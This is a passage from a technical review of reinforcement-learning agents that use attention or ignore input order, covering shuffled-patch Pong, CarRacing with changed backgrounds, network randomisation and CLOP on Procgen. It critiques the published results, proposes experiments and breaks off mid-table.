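The most informative failure came when they replaced the grass with random coloured noise. Tang's code redraws this noise at every frame. The trained agent scored −58 ± 12. A car that collects nothing for 1,000 frames scores −100, so if the episodes ran to the end, the agent covered about 4% of the track. All its selected patches lay on the noise, although the road and its position relative to the car had not changed.

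The failure follows from how the agent's two modules are connected. The first selects ten patches based on local appearance, and the controller receives only their coordinates, so it depends entirely on layout. A bar or blob that ranks outside the top ten has no direct effect on the controller, which explains the agent's robustness. But the same cutoff also explains the collapse. If ten patches of background noise outrank every patch of road, the controller receives no information about the road, even though the layout of the scene is intact.

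### Driving by the gaps

A new agent trained in the noise scored 577 ± 243 with the usual ten patches, so the frames still contained enough information to get round much of the track, though it drove far worse than on grass. But it still attended only to the noise, not the road. Tang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the controller had learned to avoid the positions it received. Tang and Ha (2020), in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, suggest more specifically that it estimated the lane's position from the number of selected patches on the left and right of the screen.

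The scores with other numbers of patches support this. Tang and colleagues had thought that using fewer patches might force the agent to attend to the road, but with five it still chose noise and scored 452 ± 210. With 20 it scored 660 ± 259. A controller that counts patches on each side should improve with more patches, because they give a better estimate of how the noise is divided. If 60% of the noise is on the left and patches fall on it independently, the share of patches on the left varies from frame to frame with a standard deviation of 0.22 for five patches, 0.15 for ten and 0.11 for 20.

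It is less clear why evolution did not find a vote that favours the road. Part of the reason may be that the voting rule can't single out middle values such as grey. Pinto points out that purely linear layers have this limit, and adds a nonlinear step to the attention module to address it. For any voting patch, the score of a candidate is a weighted sum of the candidate's pixel values plus a constant. In Tang's code, the black panel has pixel values of 0, the road 0.4, and the noise 0.5 on average. A plain patch of road therefore always scores between a plain patch of panel and the average patch of noise, so it can't be any voter's first choice. This doesn't rule out patches with the road's edge or the coloured markers, which the original agent favoured. Evolution may also have settled early on the noise. Pinto found that a controller adapts to the current choice of patches, which makes it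 hard for evolution to switch to a better one.

The retrained agent still relies on layout, but now on the layout of the background. It finds the road as the region without selected patches. The noise fills exactly the area outside the road, so its outline carries the same information as the road's edge. Relying on it is therefore not a shortcut, as it would be if the noise had nothing to do with the task. A map of selected patches can also be misleading, because every highlighted patch lies on noise that looks irrelevant, yet the patches' positions help to steer the car.

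Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their milder modifications were "catered to attention-based methods". They did not change the appearance of the objects that matter, and they expect that if they did, their agent might do as badly as methods without such attention, or worse. One such test on CarRacing would be to repaint the red and white markers at the bends, which would change the patches that receive the most votes but leave the road's layout intact.

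## AttentionNeuron: playing Pong from shuffled patches

AttentionAgent's controller works from patch positions alone. AttentionNeuron, a network layer that Tang and Ha presented in 2021, receives the contents of all the patches but no information about their positions. A Pong agent with this layer wins by the maximum score of 21 on shuffled screens. This may not mean that Pong can be played without spatial arrangement, because the agent loses nearly every point if the patches change places every 25 steps. The layer's design also makes it hard to explain how the agent locates the ball.

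### Why attention with fixed queries ignores order

Let x be a list of inputs and x[s] the same list reordered by a permutation s. A function f is permutation invariant if f(x[s]) = f(x) for every s. A function h is permutation equivariant if h(x[s]) = h(x)[s] for every s, so reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. For example, summing a list of numbers is invariant, and doubling each number is equivariant. An equivariant function must return as many items as it receives, but an invariant one can return any number of items.

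Whether self-attention is invariant or equivariant depends on its queries, and writing its steps as one formula shows why. For a query qᵢ, the output is

yᵢ = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d).

The key kⱼ and the value vⱼ both come from the content of patch j, so they stay together when the patch moves to another slot. Reordering the patches only changes the order in which the terms in the numerator and denominator are added, which doesn't affect either sum. So if qᵢ is constant, yᵢ stays the same. Tang and Ha took the idea of constant queries from the Set Transformer, an earlier network for unordered data.

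Suppose there are only three patches, and that keys and values are single numbers:

| Patch | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 4 |
| Paddle | 0.69 | 8 |
| Ball | 1.61 | 16 |

For a fixed query of 1, the exponentials are 1, 2 and 5, so the weights are 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8. The output is 0.5 + 2 + 10 = 12.5. If the patches arrive in the order ball, background, paddle, the sum becomes 10 + 0.5 + 2, which is still 12.5. A second fixed query of −1 gives most weight to the background and produces 6.6 in either order. The layer therefore outputs the pair (12.5, 6.6) for every arrangement of the three patches.

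If each patch now supplies its own query, equal to its key, the order background, paddle, ball gives outputs of 9.3, 11.6 and 13.9. The order ball, background, paddle gives 13.9, 9.3 and 11.6. Each output moves with its patch, so this version is equivariant.

### From patches to a grid

For Pong, the agent turns the last four frames into an action in six steps:

1. It cuts the stack of frames into the usual 196 patches.
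2. For each patch, it subtracts every frame from the next. The result is three small difference images, or 108 numbers, which are zero wherever nothing changed. It appends the previous action as six more numbers, one per possible action, and a learned matrix turns these 114 numbers into a key of 32.
3. A second learned matrix turns the patch's 144 raw values into a value vector of 32 numbers.
4. It compares each of 400 fixed queries with all 196 keys, and uses the resulting weights to average the 196 value vectors.
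5. It arranges the 400 averages in a 20 by 20 grid.
6. A convolutional network processes this grid like an image with 32 channels and outputs a score for each of the six actions.

All patches go through the same two matrices, so no weight is tied to a particular position on the screen. Tang and Ha describe the layer as a collection of identical "sensory neurons", one per patch, whose messages the attention step combines.

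The 400 queries must differ, or every cell of the grid would hold the same average. Each query therefore starts from a code for its place in the list, and a third learned matrix converts this code to 32 numbers. The codes distinguish the cells of the output grid but contain no information about where a patch lies on the screen.

Keys come from changes between frames, so movement determines how much weight each patch gets. The values, which determine what a patch contributes, come from its appearance. Most of a Pong screen stays still. By this description, all still patches have the same key, so a motionless paddle gets the same weight as empty background from any given query.

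The attention layer's three matrices have about 8,500 weights in total, and the convolutional network has about 1.7 million. Most of the convolutional network's weights are in a dense layer like the one in the ordinary Atari network, with separate weights for every cell of a grid. In AttentionNeuron, each cell corresponds to a query rather than a place on the screen, so moving the patches doesn't change which weights apply to them.

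The Pong agent has no memory beyond the four stacked frames and the previous action. For tasks with sensor readings instead of images, Tang and Ha compute each key with an LSTM, which accumulates information about one reading over time. In these tasks, the previous action helps distinguish the many readings that look alike. For example, a walking robot's joint angles have the same range and vary in similar ways, but each responds differently to a given movement.

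### Controls with shuffled sensor readings

In the cart-pole task, an ordinary network fell from 593 to 38 points when its five inputs changed places. Tang and Ha also used the task to test extra inputs. The AttentionNeuron agent scored 471 when it received every reading twice, practically the same as with five inputs, and 461 when it received the five readings and five channels of random noise. An ordinary network trained on the duplicated readings fell from 593 to 137 when noise replaced the duplicates. An attention layer can accept extra inputs without retraining because the size of its output depends on the number of queries. However, Tang and Ha halved the layer's output in these tests because this version of the layer adds up its inputs without averaging them.

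The second control was Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with 28 readings and eight joints. Each row gives the mean score and standard deviation.

| Ant policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, normal order | 2,700 ± 28 |
| Ordinary network, shuffled inputs | 232 ± 112 |
| AttentionNeuron, evolved, shuffled inputs | 2,576 ± 75 |
| AttentionNeuron, cloned from the ordinary network, shuffled inputs | 2,034 ± 948 |
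| Larger AttentionNeuron network, cloned, shuffled inputs | 2,579 ± 457 |

The ordinary network again lost over 90% of its score. The small cloned agent was much less reliable than an evolved agent of the same design, and Tang and Ha suggest it was too small to imitate a teacher that works so differently. The larger cloned agent reached the evolved agent's average score, but its scores still varied six times as much.

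Tang and Ha report no comparable scores for other policies on the shuffled image tasks. They write that AttentionAgent and another image-based driving agent "will simply fail" on shuffled CarRacing, and they describe the ordinary Pong policy as unable to handle permutations. They are very likely right about the Pong policy, given its slot-specific dense layer. A measured score would show how completely it fails and provide a baseline for the shuffled-screen result.

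### A perfect score on shuffled screens

Tang and Ha trained the Pong agent by behaviour cloning because evolution becomes impractical for a network with 1.7 million weights. They recorded 1,000 games played by a teacher, an ordinary policy trained with PPO on normal screens. They then trained the AttentionNeuron agent to reproduce the teacher's scores for the six actions by minimising the mean squared difference. A convolutional network after the attention layer worked better than a fully connected one.

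The resulting agent scored 21 ± 0 over 100 test games, winning every game without conceding a point. It can do this with normal or shuffled screens because a fixed shuffle doesn't change the layer's output.

The layer also accepts an incomplete set of patches, since missing patches drop out of the weighted averages. Tang and Ha trained agents with different shares of the patches removed at random, then tested each agent with different shares removed. They chose the missing positions at the start of a game and kept them fixed. They averaged scores over 100 games for each combination of training and test shares. Each agent's score fell as they removed more patches in the test. An agent trained with 80% of the patches removed rarely beat the built-in opponent, but it achieved what they call a fair result when given the full set.

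*Permutation-Invariant Neural Networks for Reinforcement Learning* (Ha and Tang, 2021), a summary for a general audience, adds that an agent trained on 30% of the patches played about as well as the built-in opponent. With all the patches, it won every game. The 30% result is surprising because the agent has almost no memory. Thirty per cent of 196 is about 59 patches, so the ball is out of sight most of the time. The agent's paddle moves along a strip 14 patches high, with only about four patches visible in each column. An agent that had to compare the heights of the ball and paddle in every frame could rarely do so.

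### Reshuffling during an episode

Tang and Ha did not train their agents for the harder test, in which the order changes during an episode. The table gives means and standard deviations over 1,000 episodes for cart-pole and 100 for the other tasks.

| Steps between reshuffles | Cart-pole | Ant | Pong | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 107 ± 146 | 2,053 ± 225 | −20 ± 1 | 732 ± 161 |
| 50 | 163 ± 198 | 2,319 ± 188 | −20 ± 2 | 772 ± 163 |
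| 100 | 242 ± 254 | 2,406 ± 178 | −10 ± 12 | 768 ± 167 |
| 200 | 318 ± 310 | 2,493 ± 105 | −2 ± 17 | 774 ± 182 |
| 500 | 407 ± 380 | 2,548 ± 87 | 18 ± 9 | 805 ± 158 |
| No reshuffle | 472 ± 426 | 2,576 ± 75 | 21 ± 0 | 801 ± 147 |

Tang and Ha cite this table for their claim that the agents can still perform their tasks when the order changes several times per episode. The claim holds for Ant and CarRacing at every interval, but for Pong only at 500 steps, which is four or five reshuffles in a typical game of about 2,500 steps. The Pong videos on their demonstration page use the same interval, while the Ant video has a reshuffle every 100 frames.

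The LSTMs' memory can explain the losses on cart-pole and Ant. Each LSTM has accumulated information about one reading, so when a shuffle gives it another, it needs time to identify the new one. Consistent with this explanation, cart-pole scores rise steadily as the interval between shuffles grows. Memory therefore makes these two agents sensitive to a change of order during an episode, although the attention step itself is invariant to order.

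This explanation doesn't work for Pong, because the patches have no LSTMs. If a reshuffle rearranged all four stacked frames in the same way, the layer's output would not change, and the agent would score 21 at every interval. Its losses therefore suggest that the frames are shuffled before they are stacked. For three steps after each reshuffle, the stack contains frames in both the old and new orders. A slot that held the ball in one frame holds empty background in the next, and a paddle seems to appear somewhere else. The keys come from differences between frames, so these false movements directly affect the attention weights.

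But mixed stacks are rare. They make up 12% of steps when the patches are reshuffled every 25 steps, 1.5% when every 200, and 0.6% when every 500. If the agent played perfectly on the other 98.5% of steps in the 200-step case, its score probably wouldn't fall from 21 points to −2.

A rough calculation suggests that a single reshuffle often makes the agent lose the rally, the play for one point. At about 2,500 steps for 21 points, a rally lasts about 120 steps. Suppose the agent loses every rally that contains a reshuffle and wins all the others. It would then average about 14 points with a reshuffle every 500 steps, −7 with one every 200, and −21 with one every 100 or fewer. The measured averages are 18 and −2 for the first two intervals and −10, −20 and −20 for the shorter ones. All are higher than the estimates, as expected if the agent sometimes survives a reshuffle. The calculation assumes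 that lost rallies last as long as won ones, so only the general pattern is informative. It suggests that the agent recovers only when the next rally begins, even though its input returns to normal after three steps.

### How can the agent locate the ball?

A consequence of invariance may explain this slow recovery. If the ball in a stack of Pong frames crosses only plain background, moving its path up by exactly six pixels and changing nothing else produces a stack with the same 196 patches, a few of them in different places. An invariant layer must therefore give the same output for both stacks.

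The same holds for a move of 12, 18 or 24 pixels. An agent built as Tang and Ha describe must therefore choose the same action when the ball is 12 pixels above a given height as when it is 12 pixels below. But to play Pong well, the agent must move its paddle towards the height at which the ball will arrive. The 20 by 20 grid can't supply the missing information, because it stays the same when the ball moves by a whole patch. For the same reason, the grid can't be a map of the screen, although Tang and Ha say the layer learns to construct a two-dimensional grid representation for the convolutional network.

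The shuffled patches still contain some information about position. They show where the ball is within its patch, which way it is moving and how fast, and the same for both paddles. When the ball is next to the top or bottom border, both appear in the same patch, which reveals the ball's height. Shrinking the screen to 84 by 84 pixels may add more position information, because the grey shades at an object's edge depend on how the original pixels line up with the new ones. The previous action can also carry a little information from one step to the next, such as whether the paddle was already moving up.

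These clues might be sufficient if the agent plays nearly the same rally every time. This is an inference from the published results, and Tang and Ha do not offer it as an explanation. The Atari console has no source of randomness, so games differ only through the agent's actions and any variation the researchers add. A teacher that has found a reliable way to score may repeat it. The agent that copies it would then only need to recognise the current moment of the rally, without working out where the ball is. The ball has 36 possible positions within a patch and each paddle has six possible heights relative to the patch grid. This gives 1,296 combinations even before counting directions of movement, which is plenty to distinguish the 120 or so steps of a familiar rally.

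This account would explain why the agent won all 100 games 21 to 0, and why an agent with 30% of the patches could still play competitively. It would also explain the reshuffling scores. Three steps of wrong actions leave the paddle somewhere it never was at that moment in the teacher's games, and the patches don't contain enough information for the agent to correct the paddle's position. The next serve returns the agent to a familiar situation.

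Tang and Ha's analysis of the layer's output is also consistent with it. They projected the outputs from a test game onto a plane and found clusters of similar situations. In one cluster, the agent's paddle had moved to the bottom of the screen and stayed there. In another, the ball was out of sight, just before or after play. A layer that ignores patch order could recognise both situations from the patches' contents alone, because no patch contains the ball when it is out of sight, and a paddle at the bottom edge probably shares a patch with the border. Tang and Ha don't describe clusters based on whether the ball is above or below the paddle.

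Behaviour cloning might also explain the slow recovery. The agent trained only on the teacher's games, so it only saw the paddle in positions the teacher had chosen. Any cloned agent may do badly in an unfamiliar situation, even if it receives the whole screen in normal order. This could account for the reshuffling losses by itself, but it doesn't explain how an order-blind agent follows the ball.

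Simple experiments could distinguish between these possibilities, and Ha and Tang have released their code. One would apply each new permutation to all four stacked frames. The score should then stay at 21, and if it doesn't, the program differs from the published description in some way that matters. Another would move the paddle 12 pixels mid-rally without reshuffling, then compare the AttentionNeuron agent with an ordinary convolutional network cloned from the same teacher. If only the AttentionNeuron agent failed to recover, the missing position information would be the likely cause. Randomly varying the opponent's play or the serve would test whether the agent depends on familiar rallies.

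CarRacing differs from Pong in several ways that could explain its much smaller loss, from 801 to 732. Tang and Ha evolved the CarRacing agent in the game itself, so it had to cope with its own mistakes during training. It has an LSTM controller and a running average of the layer's output, both of which can help it through three misleading steps. A single patch is probably also more informative than in Pong, because the camera turns with the car, so the slope of a road edge within one patch indicates the car's heading. A steering error on a wide road is also easier to correct than a missed ball. Tang and Ha did not vary these factors separately, so their individual contributions are unknown.

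The perfect Pong score therefore shows only that an agent can win using local content in the situations that arise in its own games. The six-pixel argument suggests that local content isn't enough to play Pong from every position.

### Later versions of the layer

Pedersen and Risi (2022), in *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents*, showed that a network can ignore the order of its inputs without using attention. They state that no trained weight can be tied to a particular input and that, if the number of inputs is to vary, the network must combine them into a summary of fixed size, such as an average. Their network passes each input through a copy of the same small recurrent unit, averages the results, and feeds a signal from the rest of the network back to the units.

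Training on shuffled inputs is a poor substitute for such a design. An image classifier trained on photographs rotated by 10 and 20 degrees can interpolate to 15, but there is nothing halfway between two permutations. With 196 patches there are more than 10³⁶⁵ possible orders, so training can cover only a negligible share of them.

Pedersen and Risi report that their agents cope with very rapid reshuffling. Their tasks were simple, with between two and six sensor readings, so this result doesn't answer the questions about Pong. They also found that networks without recurrent units could be made insensitive to input order but were much harder to train, which suggests that memory helps a network identify its inputs.

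In *Optimizing Sensory Neurons*, Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried to make the layer learn faster on all four of Tang and Ha's tasks. They replaced the keys K with K² + 2K + Q|1 + K|, where Q stands for the fixed queries. On shuffled Pong, their agent scored 21 ± 0 after 9,000 training iterations, which took two days on their computer. The original layer scored −21 ± 2 at that point and needed 90,000 iterations, or 16 days, to converge. This supports the finding that a cloned agent can reach a perfect score on shuffled screens. However, they used the same training method and the same kind of teacher, so the perfect score could again depend on familiar rallies. Their tables include no repeat of the test with reshuffling during a game.

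The published equations for the new layer also don't specify which of Pong's 400 queries goes with which of its 196 keys in the last term. The layer remains invariant to patch order if the program computes the term for every possible pair, but not if it matches queries and keys by their place in the list, because each patch's slot then affects the result. An invariant layer can't restore the layout of a Pong screen, for the same reason the original layer can't, although Muzaffar and colleagues say that the convolutional network benefits from "the restored spatial layout".

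*Scalable Machines with Intrinsic Higher Mental-State Dynamics* (Adeel and Bilal, 2026) uses a formula of the same form, adjusting queries, keys and values to one another before the attention step. Adeel and Bilal report faster learning than a standard transformer on image classification and reinforcement-learning tasks. Their work is not fully independent of that of Muzaffar and colleagues, who thank Adeel for early guidance. Both projects aim to speed up training, and neither examines how an order-blind Pong agent follows the ball.

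## AttentionNeuron on CarRacing with replaced backgrounds

Tang and Ha also built a CarRacing agent around their order-blind layer, trained it on the usual green grass, and then replaced the grass with pictures. The agent kept driving on three of the four pictures, while AttentionAgent failed on all of them. This is the only experiment in their study that combines shuffled patches with changed backgrounds. They take it as evidence that learning from a shuffled scene helps an agent generalise, but the two agents differ in much more than their sensitivity to patch order.

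### Two layers of attention

The new agent places the AttentionNeuron layer in front of AttentionAgent's policy network:

1. It converts the last four frames to greyscale and cuts the stack into 256 patches of 6 by 6 pixels.
2. The layer turns the patches into 1,024 codes of 16 numbers, one for each fixed query, in the same way as in Pong.
3. It arranges the codes in a 32 by 32 grid, and AttentionAgent's voting module treats each code as a patch.
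4. The LSTM controller receives the grid coordinates of the ten codes with the most votes.

These coordinates are slots in the list of queries, not places on the screen as in the original AttentionAgent.

Tang and Ha evolved the agent for about 4,000 generations of 4,096 episodes each, which took ten days on 256 processors. An early version kept swerving left and right, even on straight road. They suspect the swerving made the differences between frames more informative, because the picture barely changes when the car drives straight. They stopped the swerving by replacing the layer's output mₜ with a running average, (1 − α)mₜ + αmₜ₋₁, where a small network sets α at each step.

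They write that the agent benefits from having to learn "a coherent representation of a deliberately shuffled visual scene". But shuffling can't have affected the training, because an order that stays fixed for an episode doesn't change the layer's output. The scores would be the same with or without shuffling, and evolution would select the same weights, so any benefit must come from the architecture.

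### Scores on four pictures

The pictures are labelled KOF (probably for the fighting game *The King of Fighters*), Mt. Fuji, Ukiyoe (a style of Japanese woodblock print) and DS. Tang and Ha also tested network randomisation (NetRand), both alone and combined with AttentionAgent. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) designed this training method in *Network Randomization* to make agents less sensitive to visual changes. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation over 100 episodes, without retraining on the pictures.

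| Agent | Grass (training) | KOF | Mt. Fuji | Ukiyoe | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 901 ± 54 | −81 ± 4 | −57 ± 38 | −107 ± 50 | −56 ± 23 |
| NetRand | 480 ± 144 | 20 ± 84 | 356 ± 159 | 533 ± 111 | −27 ± 34 |
| NetRand + AttentionAgent | 885 ± 64 | −51 ± 14 | 709 ± 94 | 656 ± 131 | 122 ± 134 |
| Order-blind agent | 801 ± 147 | 646 ± 189 | 503 ± 152 | 661 ± 140 | 171 ± 146 |

If an episode lasts the full 1,000 frames, a car that scores S has visited (S + 100)/1,000 of the track. By this measure, the order-blind agent covered about 90% of the track on grass, 75% on KOF, 60% on Mt. Fuji, 76% on Ukiyoe and 27% on DS. AttentionAgent covered between 2% and 4% on KOF, Mt. Fuji and DS. On Ukiyoe it scored below −100, the score of a car that never moves, which is possible because the game deducts 100 points when a car leaves the playing field.

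Tang and Ha call the order-blind agent's losses on most backgrounds mild. That fits KOF and Ukiyoe, where it lost less than a fifth of its score, but on Mt. Fuji it lost more than a third.

"The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer" attributes AttentionNeuron's lower score on grass to the time it needs to identify its inputs, the same explanation it gives for cart-pole. But the CarRacing layer has no LSTMs for its inputs, so more time would help it little. The missing position information or a harder training problem seems a more likely cause.

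### How network randomisation works

NetRand passes each training image through a convolutional layer with random weights before the policy receives it. The filters are 3 by 3 pixels and the output has the same size as the input, so the layer changes colours and fine texture but leaves every object in its place. The method draws new weights at each training iteration, so the policy has to act well on the same scene in different colours. One time in ten, the policy receives the original image, because training on randomised images alone is harder.

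Lee and colleagues also add a term to the training loss:

L = L_policy + β‖h(f(s)) − h(s)‖².

Here s is the original image, f(s) is the randomised one, and h is the output of the policy's second-to-last layer. The term penalises the network when the two images produce different internal features. To act, the trained agent processes each image with ten random filter sets and averages the resulting action probabilities.

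They tested this on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs to a coin at the far end of a level. They trained agents on one level with one background, then tested them on the same level with 26 new backgrounds. An ordinary PPO agent succeeded in every attempt on the training background but in only 34.6% of attempts on the new ones. NetRand reached 78.1%, or 76.7% without the added loss term, so nearly all the gain came from the random filters. In a larger version of the experiment, the gain shrank when they put the random layer deeper in the network, which suggests that varying the local appearance of the image helps most.

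For CarRacing, Tang and Ha used NetRand as an input layer for AttentionAgent and evolved the combination. The score rose from −57 to 709 on Mt. Fuji and from −107 to 656 on Ukiyoe, but the agent still failed on KOF. One possible reason is that a convolution turns one evenly coloured area into another, so training varied the colour of the grass but never gave it the detail of a picture. If so, the combined agent should cope with smooth pictures and fail on busy ones, which could be tested with a larger set of backgrounds.

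### Has the layer removed the background?

Tang and Ha suspect that their layer turns the original colour image into a representation without task-irrelevant information, so that the policy network no longer has to work with raw patches. Part of that change happens before the layer, since the agent first converts the frames to greyscale. The scores also show that some background information still reaches the controller, since otherwise the agent would score about 800 on every picture.

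A direct test would compare the layer's output for the same car on the same stretch of road with different backgrounds. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for NetRand. They took a frame from one CoinRun playthrough and found the frame with the most similar internal features in a playthrough with another background. Then they matched that second frame back to the first playthrough and checked whether the result was within one step of the starting frame. It was for 18.9% of frames with the ordinary agent and 67.8% with NetRand.

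Tang and Ha offer attention maps instead. They mark the patch with the largest weight for each of the 1,024 queries. Many queries have the same top patch, so only 10 to 20 of the 256 patches are marked at any time. These lie on the edges of the road, with both the training background and an unseen one.

The maps fit the explanation, but they are weak evidence for it. They show which patch has the largest weight but not how large that weight is. A marked patch could have 10% of a query's weight while the other 255 patches, most of them background, share the remaining 90%. The voting module then passes on the coordinates of only ten codes, and the maps don't show which ones. Tang and Ha also point out that the marks stay on the same parts of the scene after a shuffle, but the layer's design guarantees this whatever the agent has learned.

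Maps from DS would be more informative, because the agent drives badly there. If the marks moved from the road to the picture, this would support the idea that attention to the road explains the good scores elsewhere. If they stayed on the road, something else would have to be causing the failure.

### Other differences between the agents

Apart from its controller's lack of screen positions, the order-blind agent differs from Tang and colleagues' AttentionAgent in at least six ways, each of which could affect how well it performs with a new background.

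| | AttentionAgent | Order-blind agent | Possible effect on a new background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One colour frame | Four greyscale frames | Vivid colours can't attract attention |
| Source of the keys | Pixel values | Changes between frames and the previous action | Still areas attract less attention |
| Normalisation | Division of pixel values by 255 | Layer normalisation of patches and codes | Brightness and contrast matter less |
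| Smoothing | Only through the LSTM | LSTM and running average | Brief distractions matter less |
| Patches | 529, overlapping | 256, separate | Unclear |
| What the vote compares | Raw patches | Learned codes | Codes can give background details less influence |

Layer normalisation rescales a set of numbers to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Applying it to each patch separately would make a plain light patch and a plain dark patch look the same.

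Frame differencing may be the most important of these, and its effect depends on how the picture moves. If the picture stays still in the frame while the car drives, subtracting one frame from the next removes it from the keys completely, and the moving road edges stand out as they do on grass. If the picture lies on the ground and turns with the road, its details can produce changes as strong as those at the road's edge. With a still picture, differencing could explain much of the agent's robustness, and an agent that knows where each patch lies could use it just as well.

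The evidence on greyscale is mixed. Without NetRand, Lee and colleagues found a success rate on new CoinRun backgrounds of 26.9% in greyscale, compared with 34.6% in colour. The greyscale result varied by 13 points between runs, so the drop may not be real. In another experiment, they trained an image classifier on light dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and light cats. Greyscale raised its accuracy from 40.3% to 70.9%. Batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics from many images, didn't help on CoinRun either (31.5%), but it is too different from layer normalisation to settle the question for CarRacing.

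### Ignoring order and ignoring backgrounds

The combined NetRand agent's controller receives screen positions, so the agent is not order-blind, and Tang and Ha expect it to fail on shuffled patches. Yet it beat the order-blind agent by 206 points on Mt. Fuji, a gap far too large to be chance variation between episodes, and scored almost the same on Ukiyoe. An agent can therefore cope with these two backgrounds without ignoring patch order.

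The order-blind agent's overall lead depends on a single picture, KOF. Over all four pictures, the order-blind agent averages 495 and the combined agent 359. Without KOF, the order-blind agent averages 445 and the combined agent 496. Four different pictures, or a second training run of either agent, might have produced a different ranking.

Order-blindness doesn't guarantee robustness either, as the score of 171 on DS shows. The average brightness of all patches, for example, is the same in any order but changes whenever the background gets lighter or darker. AttentionAgent's voting module also selects the same patches in any order, yet the agent scored below zero on every picture. Conversely, a policy that uses only the road pixels, each in its proper place, is unaffected by the background but fails when the patches move.

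Ignoring patch order could still make an agent more robust. Without positions, a policy can't learn a rule such as "green in the top left corner means the road bends right", which would fail when the grass disappears. But position information can also help an agent ignore the background. The camera keeps the car at the same spot in the frame, so a network that receives each patch's position could learn to give little weight to the far corners. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

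The experiment therefore shows that an agent that ignores patch order can train on one background and drive on several new ones, much better than AttentionAgent does, but it doesn't show that ignoring patch order is the reason.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Comparing two versions of the AttentionNeuron agent would isolate the effect of order. In the first, each patch's key and value would include a code for its row and column on the screen, restoring the missing position information. In the second, every patch would get the same constant code. Both versions would have the same number of weights, but only the second would be order-blind.

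A factorial experiment would combine this choice with four others: colour or greyscale, keys from raw frames or from differences, layer normalisation on or off, and running average on or off. Five choices with two options each give 32 agents. A balanced half of them, 16, is enough to estimate the effect of each choice and the interaction between each pair, if interactions among three or more choices are small. Training each of these 16 agents five times would take 80 runs, each lasting about ten days on 256 processors.

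Faster training would help, and Muzaffar and colleagues report that their modified layer converges on CarRacing in about 700 iterations, compared with 4,000 for the original. After 800 iterations, their agent scored 827 and the original 383. Using their layer here would first require confirming that their program ignores patch order. One stated aim of their CarRacing experiment was generalisation to new conditions, but they report only learning speed and scores in the ordinary game.

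A smaller study could vary only the position codes and leave everything else as Tang and Ha had it. Let G be an agent's mean score on grass and P its mean score on the pictures, with the subscript 0 for order-blind agents and 1 for agents with positions. The effect of order-blindness on robustness is then

E = (P₀ − G₀) − (P₁ − G₁).

A positive E means that the order-blind agents lose less when the background changes. Agents with positions may drive better on grass and therefore have more points to lose, so it is fairer to compare agents with similar training scores. The study would also need many more than four pictures, since the order-blind agent's scores ranged from 171 to 661.

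Finally, the agents with position codes should be tested on shuffled screens, with the patches moved but the codes left in their slots. Evolution might find weights that ignore the codes. An agent with such weights would drive equally well on shuffled and normal screens, so comparing it with the order-blind agents would not measure the effect of position.

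## Procgen agents with swapped or averaged feature maps

AttentionNeuron's design prevents an agent from using patch positions at all. Other methods make smaller changes to ordinary convolutional networks by altering the last feature map before it reaches the dense layers. CLOP randomly swaps neighbouring cells of this map during training, and global average pooling replaces each channel with its mean. Both raise scores on unseen video game levels, possibly because ordinary networks depend too much on where things appear on the screen. But they could also help for reasons unrelated to layout, such as making the network easier to train.

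### Training levels and test levels

Much of the evidence comes from Procgen, a benchmark that Cobbe and colleagues developed in 2020. It has 16 small video games, including CoinRun, with a practically unlimited supply of levels because a program generates them. The agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses between 15 actions. In the easy setting, it trains on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps. Researchers then test it on levels from the full range without further training. The generalisation gap is the difference between its training and test scores.

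New levels differ from the training levels in layout, backgrounds and the look of their objects. This makes Procgen a broader but less specific test than the CarRacing experiments, which changed only the scenery. A large gap between performance on training levels and new levels could mean that the agent relied on backgrounds, or that it memorised good moves for particular levels.

The games also use different camera views. According to the overview by Trumpp and colleagues, the picture stays centred on the player in CaveFlyer, CoinRun, Jumper and Ninja. An object's position in the frame therefore also gives its position relative to the player, as in CarRacing. In most of the other games, the player moves around the frame. In Bigfish, for example, the player is a fish that grows by eating smaller fish and has to avoid larger ones. An enemy in the top left corner may be close to the player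 or far away.

### How CLOP swaps cells

CLOP stands for "channel-consistent local permutations". Bertoin and Rachelson designed it to reduce observational overfitting. They add it after the last convolutional layer of an Impala-CNN, where it works as follows in each training pass:

1. It puts the cells of the feature map in a random order.
2. For each cell in turn, it picks one of the cell's direct neighbours at random.
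3. With probability α, it swaps the contents of the two cells, in all channels together.

At test time it leaves the map unchanged.

Take a grid of two rows and three columns, in which each letter stands for the full list of channel values in one cell, and let α be 0.5. One pass might go like this:

| Cell visited | Neighbour drawn | Swap? | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | A B C | D E F |
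| Top middle | Top left | Yes | B A C | D E F |
| Bottom left | Top left | No | B A C | D E F |
| Top right | Bottom right | Yes | B A F | D E C |
| Bottom middle | Bottom right | Yes | B A F | D C E |
| Top left | Top middle | No | B A F | D C E |
| Bottom right | Bottom middle | No | B A F | D C E |

Most contents end up no more than one cell from where they started. C moved down and then left, because a cell's contents can take part in more than one swap.

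For a Procgen screen, the final grid has 8 by 8 cells, so moving one cell corresponds to moving 8 pixels. Bertoin and Rachelson used α = 0.3 for 12 of the 16 games. At that rate, a cell away from the edges has a probability of 0.7 × (1 − 0.3/4)⁴, or about 51%, of not being swapped. With α = 0.8, their highest value, this falls to about 8%. Even then, the disturbance is much smaller than in a patch shuffle, which moves a typical Pong patch 28 pixels in each direction.

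The method assumes that a good action usually stays good if objects move slightly. Bertoin and Rachelson acknowledge that a swap may move something important and pair the new picture with the wrong action, but they expect this to be rare because most of the screen is irrelevant to the task.

The swaps apply only to the part of the network that chooses actions. PPO also trains a critic, which estimates future reward and helps judge how good each action was. The critic only evaluates situations from the agent's recent experience, so it does little harm if the critic overfits, and this may even make the training signal more accurate. In the few games tested with swaps in both parts, scores were lower.

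### Gains and losses after 25 million steps

Bertoin and Rachelson compared CLOP with plain PPO on all 16 games, with five training runs per game. The table shows nine of them.

| Game | Picture centred on player | PPO, training / test | CLOP, training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | No | 18.1 / 4.3 | 26.9 / 19.2 |
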